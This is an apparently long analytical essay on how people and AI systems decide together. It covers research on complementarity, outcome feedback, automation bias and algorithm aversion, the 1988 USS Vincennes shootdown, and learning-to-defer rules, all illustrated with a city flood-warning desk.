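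Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this for image recognition. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They gave the same 4,800 images to several neural networks. Some pictures baffled nearly all the people but almost none of the networks, and others did the reverse. The researchers then estimated the correlation in confidence between pairs of classifiers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. It was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network, so a second opinion is more useful when it pairs a person with a network.

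Even when two networks were each more accurate than people, pairing one of them with a person could therefore beat pairing them with each other. But mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. The researchers calculated that the gap in accuracy could be larger if the errors were less related. It would still have a limit, because a forecaster who is far worse than the model adds too much noise.

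A statistical model, not a person, combined the answers in that study, weighting them by confidence and by the typical mistakes of each side. The result therefore shows that a formula could extract useful information from the answers, but an official looking at a screen may not be able to do the same. The contrast with the meta-analyses suggests that much of the loss occurs when a person tries to combine the two opinions by intuition.

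#### Different information and different abilities

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of such differences. The person or the AI may have information that the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the software has only the scan. Or both may have the same information and process it differently.

An example with 25 cases shows the difference between what a team could gain and what it does gain. The AI gets 13 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The person is therefore right on eight of the AI's 13 failures, and a team that always picked the right partner would make only five errors. In the example, the team makes nine. It uses the person's correct answer on three of those eight cases and solves three of the five that both got wrong, because discussion can produce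 an answer neither had reached alone. But it also gets two cases wrong that the AI would have got right. The team therefore makes four fewer errors than the AI alone, out of a possible 13. An organisation that looked only at the total would see a modest success and miss the two cases where the person made the result worse.

Their first experiment tested the effect of giving people information the AI lacked. An AI estimated house prices from the street, the city, the size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants estimated 15 prices, saw the AI's figures and then gave their final estimates. One group had the same data as the AI, and the other also saw a photograph of each house. The table gives the average error.

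| | Same data as the AI | With a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the pair did about as well as the AI alone, and the small difference could be chance. With it, the pair's error was 9% lower than the AI's, even though people alone were still much worse than the AI. People who had the photograph also made better use of the AI, although the extra information might have been expected to make them ignore it. They captured 45% of the gain available from picking the better estimate, compared with 34% in the group without the photograph.

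In the second experiment everyone saw the same distorted images, but the researchers trained two AIs, one in the normal way and the other to do well on images that people find hard. On the 15 test images both AIs had an error rate of 27%, and people alone had an error rate of about 30%. People got 25% wrong when working with the ordinary AI and only 15% wrong with the AI trained to complement them, so both pairs achieved synergy.

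For the second result, the researchers picked 15 images on which the two AIs were equally accurate. Over the full set of test images, the complementary AI made more errors than the ordinary one, 34% to 27%. The experiment therefore shows that different abilities help when accuracy is the same, but not how much accuracy a buyer should give up for them. Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and faced no time pressure, which made it easier for them to contribute.

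The photograph of the house made the difference between matching the AI and beating it, so before adding a person to a decision, it seems worth asking what information they would have that the AI lacks. On a city's flood desk, a duty officer who sees only the software's forecast has no such information, but one who can phone a resident or look at a camera on the escape road does.

### Learning when to trust the AI

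People usually need experience to know when to believe a partner. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that most gave participants no chance to gain it. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants weren't told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the studies provided feedback in any condition.

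The researchers then compared average synergy with and without it:

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true average probably lies. Across all studies, the evidence that feedback is associated with higher synergy is tentative. The evidence is much stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, and explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. Where the AI gave no explanations, the analysis showed no support for a difference between studies with and without feedback.

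People may need to learn the right answers in past cases before they can use an explanation to check the AI. Suppose the flood software predicts that the stream will overflow because the upper gauge rose quickly. An officer who has seen how fifty such warnings turned out may know that this gauge sticks after heavy rain. An officer who has never seen an outcome can judge only whether the explanation sounds sensible, and may trust a wrong forecast more because it does. This would also explain why explanations seemed to make no difference in the 2024 review, which averaged over cases with and without feedback on the right answers. It fits less easily with the 2026 update, where explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but a tool can increase those gains and still leave the pair performing worse than the AI alone.

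Nobody has shown that the feedback caused the difference. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without it. The comparison is between studies with different researchers and tasks, and those that gave feedback may also have had clearer questions or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis, including each factor from the original review in turn, and the direction of the results did not change, but this cannot rule out the effect of unrecorded differences. The most favourable estimate in the table, +0.30, comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

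The true effect might be larger, because most studies report only an average over the whole session, which mixes participants' early, uninformed answers with their later, better-informed ones. In the three studies with data for each task, participants learned to side with a better AI as they went along, if the task gave them useful signals about when the AI was right.

### Experiments without a findable right answer

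Many experiments on people working with AI never gave participants what they needed to use its advice well. This challenges the usual explanation for missing synergy, which is that people are bad at using advice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose testing whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best response from only the information provided. If not, a poor score doesn't show that the participant reasoned badly.

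Suppose, for example, that an experimenter tells participants that a warning tool is right 80% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming, and asks them to answer "flood" or "no flood". If the tool predicts a flood and half the evenings in the experiment bring floods, the chance of a flood is 80% and the participant should agree. If only 3% of evenings bring floods, the chance is about 11%, so a participant who wants to be right most often should answer "no flood". A participant who doesn't know how common floods are cannot tell which answer is better. An experimenter who then records "relied too much on the AI" is penalising a wrong guess about how often floods occur in the experiment.

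The participant also needs to know how the experimenter will score the answers. If the experimenter penalizes a missed flood ten times as heavily as a false alarm, even an 11% chance of flooding justifies a warning.

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one condition, and only seven did so in all conditions. They also counted only seven studies in which the experimenters clearly judged answers by the same rule they used to pay participants for them.

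This objection affects the interpretation of the averages more than the averages themselves. If researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI, and those with it score higher, the AI caused the improvement, whatever the participants knew. The pair's shortfall against the AI alone is real in the same sense. But it doesn't show that people can't tell when an AI is wrong, because some participants may have had no way to tell. Together with the missing feedback, this means the published average probably understates what well-informed, practised people could achieve with AI, though nobody yet knows by how much.

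Real officials also lack a complete description of their problem, but they have local knowledge, goals and a stake in the result, none of which an online participant brings to a quick task about strangers' houses. Laboratory experiments can therefore underestimate people's judgement as well as overestimate it.

### What this means for crises and adoption decisions

The experiments rarely resemble an evacuation decision. In most of them, participants answer many similar questions in one sitting and the researcher already knows the answers, whereas a city official may decide on a handful of evacuations in a career. The 2026 update is less relevant to flood forecasting than its size suggests, because it excluded simple predictive models and covered only generative AI.

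Feedback is easier to get in crisis decisions than in technology adoption, which matters if feedback is what makes teams of people and AI work well. After a flood warning, the stream's level by morning shows whether the forecast was right, whatever the official ordered. An official could also gain experience from ordinary rainy nights, or from exercises that replay records of past storms. A council that turns down a detection system never finds out how it would have performed, and one that buys it may wait years for a serious flood, by which time staff and software will have changed.

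The averages also measure success in a way that may not match what a city wants. In the earlier example of a thousand evenings with thirty floods, an evacuation costs $2 million and prevents a loss of $100 million. Suppose the AI alone misses two floods and causes 28 needless evacuations, while an anxious officer using the same AI misses one flood and causes 60. The pair makes 61 mistakes to the AI's 30, which an experiment on accuracy would count as a clear loss. But a missed flood costs $98 million more than a timely evacuation, while a needless evacuation costs $2 million. The AI's mistakes therefore cost $252 million and the pair's cost $218 million, so the city is better off with the officer. The result could just as easily be reversed with an officer who hates false alarms. A test has to count the costs the council cares about, so the council has to decide first what those are.

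Calculating synergy also requires knowing whether the person or the AI does better alone, because synergy compares the pair with the better of the two. A city can find this out for flood forecasts by running the software and its own forecasters on the same past storms. For a decision such as whether to adopt the software at all, there may be no comparable past cases and no agreed right answer, and then nobody can calculate synergy. The experiments give little guidance on such decisions.

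These findings are more useful to the council when it is buying software. A supplier may truthfully report that emergency staff make better forecasts with its product than without it. Most experiments find this improvement, called augmentation, and staff would show it even if they blindly followed a good model. The council should also ask how the software did on the same storms without staff corrections. If it did better alone, the council needs some other reason to have staff adjust the forecast, such as knowledge of the roads that the software doesn't have.

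## When people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

If a person decides with an AI's advice and scores below the AI alone, that person is rejecting some right advice and not catching enough wrong advice to make up for it. Automation bias means following a machine when it is wrong, or missing what it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a stream will flood tonight, there are four outcomes:

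| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right answer | Wrong answer (algorithm aversion) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong answer (automation bias) | Right answer (error caught) |

### How many errors a person has to catch

Three numbers determine how often the person and the AI are right together:

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the AI's own accuracy, c is the share of its right advice that the person follows, and d is the share of its wrong advice that the person overrides. "Following" means ending up with the AI's answer, even if the person had it in mind from the start.

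If flood software is right 90% of the time and a duty officer follows 95% of its right forecasts, then out of 1,000 forecasts, 900 are right, and the officer follows 855 of those and rejects 45. If the officer also catches 30 of the 100 wrong forecasts, the total is 885 correct decisions, fewer than the 900 the city would get by always following the software. If the officer catches 50, the total is 905 and the check is worth having. The officer breaks even by catching 45 wrong forecasts, which offsets the 45 right ones rejected.

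In general, the person improves on the AI only if d is greater than a(1 − c)/(1 − a). For an officer who always follows 95% of right advice, the catch rate needed to break even rises steeply as the software improves:

| AI's accuracy | Share of wrong advice the officer must catch |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

At 99% there are only ten wrong forecasts in a thousand to catch, while the officer is rejecting about fifty right ones.

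The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a city would consider some worse than others. It also assumes that anyone who overrides a wrong answer chooses the right one. When there are more than two options, a person can reject a bad evacuation route and pick another bad one, so d should count only the overrides that end in a right answer.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

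In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both errors in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They gave the cadets a task that members of the public in nine countries had already done. They then compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. After each answer, most received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether its recommendation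 was right.

The study measured the two errors using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation (automation bias) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after a right recommendation (algorithm aversion) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
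| Automation bias in the regression | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including rounds with right advice, where this error was impossible. The regression covers only rounds with wrong advice, about half the total, so its figures are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

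The aversion figures are harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about 90% of the right advice, which is hard to believe. With 702 people doing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to switch, which would explain the high figure. For the same reason, these percentages cannot be used as c and d in the formula.

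Equal rates of "aversion" could also hide a real difference between the groups. During practice, cadets got 77% of the aircraft right and the public 52%. If each group had 100 rounds with right advice, and first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets would start out wrong in 23 rounds and the public in 48. Cadets would switch in about 11 rounds and the public in about 10, so cadets would ignore about half of the corrections they needed and the public about four-fifths. These fractions are only illustrative, because first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, but the study's finding that the groups were equally averse is weaker than its finding on automation bias.

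Even that finding does not show that West Point's training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between. The cadets were also better at the task, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and cadets are not yet officers. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, such as when a duty officer doesn't check the stream because no alarm has sounded.

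### A little knowledge and a very good machine

The public sample came from a larger survey experiment with about 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this experiment to test whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They scored each participant's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more selective.

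The curve alone doesn't prove this, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Stronger evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than spoiled a right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. However, only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully, so there is little data at the top of the scale. In the later comparison with the cadets, background in AI did not predict automation bias, although that analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise followed by a fall. A short introductory course might therefore increase staff's reliance on AI before it improves their judgement of when to rely on it, and an organisation that offers one should check for this.

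Consistent accuracy can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checks rarely find a mistake. An officer who checks every forecast finds a mistake about once in ten checks if the software is 90% accurate, and once in fifty if it is 98% accurate.

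Checking a more accurate system less can be reasonable. If the officer catches half the errors of the 90% system, 50 wrong forecasts in 1,000 get through. If the officer grows complacent with the 98% system and catches only a fifth, 16 get through. Automation bias, measured as the share of wrong forecasts the officer accepts, has risen from 50% to 80%, but the residents are safer. They are in danger when a kind of storm new to the software lowers its accuracy to 70% without anyone noticing, because the officer will still be checking as if it were 98%.

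### Cognitive surrender

People who have a chatbot to ask can also adopt its answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from using a calculator for part of a problem, where the person is still reasoning.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

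In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half the questions. They followed 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, including questions on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

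The 79.8% overstates how much people surrendered to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, so some participants who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Following the chatbot was also a reasonable policy on average. If these accuracy rates stayed the same regardless of the chatbot's quality, people would do better with it than alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants had good reason to expect much higher accuracy from ChatGPT, and nobody had told them that the researchers had sabotaged it. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

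The experiments recorded what people answered and how confident they were. Someone who has stopped thinking can give the same answers as someone who has sensibly decided that the chatbot is usually right, so the results don't establish a third mode of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work to managers as the discovery of one.

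The second experiment is the most relevant to crises, because it gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Regular users of the chatbot under the same pressure got 71.3% right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was wrong. There was no reliable sign that time pressure made people worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones when deciding whether to follow it, but it did make it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across all three experiments, people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. Under time pressure, these figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. In a crisis, an officer with 30 seconds may realise that a forecast is wrong but not have time to work out a correct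 one.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They made both errors less often than the control group, overriding 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0%, and following 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 87.6%. This helps fill a gap in the research, because none of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned feedback at random. But Shaw and Nave combined feedback with pay, so the results can't show which of them helped. The treatment also raised accuracy on a question answered without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so some of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the questions rather than judging the chatbot better.

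### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as obeying it. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

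The official record differs on that point. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, states that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. People had to do that. Aegis did track the aircraft's movement correctly. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily at about 385 knots, reaching almost 13,000 feet when the crew fired the first missile. The crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and speeding up, and the ship's report afterwards put it at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

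The crew made at least two mistakes. Early on, an operator picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so he had to adjust its range by hand. After this mistake, the team expected an F-14.

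Later, an enlisted sailor repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own screen. A medical team suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misperceive information that doesn't fit what they are sure is happening.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy historian's account, adds a cause in the system's design. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474. The computer then matched it to another ship's track, relabelled it 4131, and gave the old number to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

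The other ship was the frigate USS Sides. Its captain saw the aircraft climbing, noticed that it gave off none of the radar signals expected of an F-14, and concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis system, had better information. He could not see what Aegis was showing, and the Vincennes crew had lost track of it.

Algorithm aversion only loosely describes what happened, because the problem was more that the crew failed to look at Aegis than that they distrusted it, and Aegis had given them measurements, not advice. The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

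A fully automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. Even without the mistaken F-14 label, the system would have shown an unidentified aircraft, presumed hostile, flying towards the ship from a partly military airfield and not answering warnings, and a machine programmed to fire on any such aircraft would have fired.

### Remedies for one error and for both

Making people more suspicious of software can lower joint accuracy, even if it reduces automation bias. In the flood example, where the software is 90% accurate, suppose a training course raises the officer's catch rate from 30% to 50% but lowers the share of right forecasts that the officer follows from 95% to 90%. Joint accuracy falls from 88.5% to 86%, because the officer catches 20 more errors in every 1,000 forecasts but rejects 45 more right forecasts. With software this accurate, a one-point change in the percentage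 of right advice followed affects joint accuracy as much as a nine-point change in the percentage of wrong advice caught. A general warning therefore improves accuracy only if it barely reduces trust in right advice. It may also fail to reduce automation bias, since The Straits Times notes that many people trust machines after being told not to.

Reassurance can make people trust an adviser too much. In both aircraft experiments, people were more willing to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The cadets were more sensitive to the description than the comparison group, and their rate of switching rose from 4.6% to 8.5%. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the description, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other and the extra trust did not help the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see the increase as a sign of well-calibrated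 trust, which it might be in real life. A statement about testing helps only if it is true and applies to the conditions at hand.

Warnings and reassurance both change how much people trust a machine overall. To reduce both errors, people need to get better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice, as those who received pay and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Even then, they may do worse than the AI alone. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people followed and overrode it at the rates in that experiment, joint accuracy would be about 81% in the control group and about 87% with pay and feedback. To match the AI, people would have to catch about 70% of its errors, and those with pay and feedback caught 42%.

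Airlines train pilots in how the automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand now and then, which also helps to maintain their skills. A pilot who knows the conditions in which a mode fails can distrust it then and rely on it otherwise. A flood officer could similarly learn which gauges stick and which storms make the model's forecasts unreliable.

After the Vincennes disaster, the reviewers mostly proposed changes to what people see and whom they ask. The large displays that Rogers relied on could not show altitude, so he had to depend on what others told him. Crowe wanted the navy to consider having them show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. This would have made a correct reading harder to overlook, but if the radar had been wrong, the same display would have shown everyone the wrong reading. A better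 display makes people less likely to miss correct output, but it doesn't by itself help them catch errors.

An independent source can help with both errors. If Rogers had asked the Sides what its radar showed, the answer would have supported Aegis and contradicted his crew. If Aegis had been faulty, the answer might have exposed the fault. But asking takes time, and Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, most of which he spent fighting the boats. Crowe accepted that nobody can check every report in combat, but he wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm the important ones, particularly any that change the captain's view of the situation just as he is about to fire.

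## Choosing which decisions reach a person in an emergency

The captain of the Vincennes had to judge one aircraft, but an emergency desk can face dozens of urgent questions in an hour, too many for its staff to look at each one closely. A deferral rule determines which cases the machine decides and which go to a person. Armed forces need such a rule for possible targets, and cities need one for flood alerts.

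### When to ask a person

The basic rule compares expected losses. An expected loss is the harm each possible mistake would do, multiplied by its probability and added up. The machine should send a case to a person when

M > H + D

where M is the machine's expected loss on that case, H is the person's, and D is the cost of the person's time and of the delay.

In the earlier flood example, a needless evacuation wastes $2 million, and a missed flood costs $98 million more than a timely evacuation. The software orders an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to phone a resident and check a camera, and each minute of delay adds $1 million to the damage if a flood is coming.

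| Chance of a flood | Software's choice | Software's expected loss (M) | Expected cost of a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stay | $0.10 million | $0.01 million |
| 1% | Stay | $0.98 million | $0.10 million |
| 3% | Evacuate | $1.94 million | $0.30 million |
| 50% | Evacuate | $1.00 million | $5.00 million |
| 90% | Evacuate | $0.20 million | $9.00 million |

M is also the most that asking could save, since even a perfect officer can't reduce the loss below zero. At 3%, an officer who would reduce the expected loss to $0.5 million is worth asking, because that loss plus the cost of the delay is $0.8 million, which is less than M. At 50%, even a perfect officer wouldn't save enough to justify the delay.

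The evening with a 50% chance of a flood is one of the worst times to ask a person, because it is clear what to do even though the flood is uncertain. A simpler rule, which sends people the cases where the software's predictions are least certain, would ask them that evening.

The table covers the case where residents stay put while the officer checks. The city could instead sound the sirens first and let the officer cancel the alarm. This would avoid the harm caused by delay, but cancelling could leave an evacuation half finished, which has its own harms.

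D has to include the value of whatever else the officer would have done with the ten minutes a check takes. In the 0.1% row, a check could save up to $90,000, but a city might have hundreds of streets at 0.1%, and an officer who is checking one can't check another at the same time.

### How software learns when to ask

Nobody knows M and H for a new case, so software has to estimate them from old ones. Methods that do this are called "learning to defer". Much later work builds on the method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). It needs past cases, each with the information available at the time, the right answer and the expert's answer. The software learns to score each possible answer and an extra option, "ask the expert". Training raises the score of the right answer in every case, and raises the score of "ask the expert" in the cases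 the expert got right. For a new case, the software chooses the option with the highest score.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule that such a system would follow if it learned perfectly. The system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the machine's best answer. This version of the rule treats all errors as equally bad and does not penalize delay.

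*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) includes a version that does set a price:

cost of asking = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here α is the weight given to an expert's mistake and β is a fixed charge for each question. A fixed charge might suit a hospital that pays a specialist for each scan. It fits the flood example badly, because the expected cost of a ten-minute delay ranges from $10,000 to $9 million depending on the forecast.

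These methods also need a lot of data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tested deferral with a limit on how many cases each expert could take, and found significantly worse results with fewer training examples. A city might have records of three evacuation decisions by one officer, which is far too few to learn from. It will have many more records of routine alerts, such as stuck gauges and blocked drains, and could more realistically learn a rule for those.

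### When the estimates are wrong

The software's estimate of its own expected loss depends on its forecast. If it puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% when a sound forecast would be 5%, it calculates a loss of about $0.1 million instead of the real $4.9 million, and the officer never sees the case.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a rule referring low-confidence cases to a person would have referred almost none. With clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases where a model was least confident improved accuracy on the rest. This benefit disappeared as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models, setting cases aside reduced accuracy on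 the rest. A standard correction for overconfidence, fitted on clean images, made no real difference.

The clouds were artificial, and the researchers added simple classifiers to fixed models instead of fully retraining them, so a purpose-built flood system might do better. Still, a flood service will need its images most when the sky is cloudy. Lehmann and colleagues suggest checking whether an image looks unlike the training data instead of relying on the model's confidence, but they leave open how well this would work.

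A deferral rule learned from data can still send people the wrong cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested learned rules on medical images degraded by noise and blur. One rule consistently sent people the images that the machine had classified correctly and left the machine with those it had misclassified. Lowering the penalty for referring an image, which should increase referrals, sometimes reduced them.

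#### Tired reviewers

The estimate of the person's performance can be wrong too. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A rule based on their average performance would send them too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

Mou and colleagues therefore trained a rule to follow changes in a person's accuracy. They tested it on the recorded answers of three people who each labelled 200 photographs. It raised the joint accuracy of person and machine by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points compared with a fixed rule, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Their other experiments, which included chest X-rays and hate speech, used a simulated expert.

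Such a system can measure how well a person is doing only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired officer, it has no way to detect that the officer has recovered after a break. The researchers suggest sending an occasional case to check.

Sending cases to people also causes some of their fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed a rule that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled. It can keep a moderately hard case away from an officer at 9 p.m. so that the officer is fresher for a harder one at midnight. The rule beat other deferral methods on four image datasets. But the researchers simulated the human performance, assuming that accuracy rises briefly as a person warms up and then falls without recovery. The test therefore shows only that the rule can work if real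 people's accuracy changes in this way.

A rule that refers fewer cases to people as they tire leaves more decisions to the machine late in a long emergency, when conditions may differ most from its training data. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this can weaken oversight if the machine is also wrong, and say that experts should always be able to override the machine.

#### Reviewers who see an unusual mix of cases

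Deferral can make people less accurate even when they aren't tired. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods tend to send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images, three methods sent people only about a tenth of all cases but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

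The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of all the galaxies were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when one in ten was. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were the majority.

This is the reverse of a well-known problem in baggage screening, where people miss dangerous objects because they are rare. The participants may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. An officer who has dismissed thirty false alarms might likewise order an evacuation on the thirty-first, thinking one of them must be real. The participants were untrained and received no feedback, so experienced staff might be less affected. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help, but the study did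 not test this.

### 120 alerts an hour

Suppose flood software produces 120 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would occupy four people without a break. If the city has only two, they can give each alert one minute, or give half the alerts two minutes and leave the other 60 unseen. If they check every alert properly in the order it arrives, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After three hours, a new alert waits another three hours to be checked.

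A reviewer who has one minute for each of the 120 alerts may need most of it to open the alert and find the street on a map. This approach looks best in the records because a person has approved every alert. Suppose 12 of the 120 alerts are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong alerts when spending two minutes on each, but only a fifth when spending one.

| Arrangement | Alerts reviewed per hour | Wrong alerts among them | Wrong alerts caught |
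|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one minute each | 120 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Two people, two minutes for a random half | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Two people, two minutes for the half a good filter picks | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Four people, two minutes each | 120 | 12 | 6 |

Checking every alert quickly catches the fewest errors, although it leaves the most complete record of human approval. It would catch more errors than checking a random half only if reviewers could catch more than a quarter of the wrong alerts in one minute.

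*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers keep receiving more material than they can check. This is likely when material is cheap to produce, review capacity grows slowly, and the reviewers or their organisation take the blame for errors. Flood alerts fit this description well. Connecting another hundred gauges to the software may cost little, while Honolulu's emergency manager had to ask the council for money to hire eight more people.

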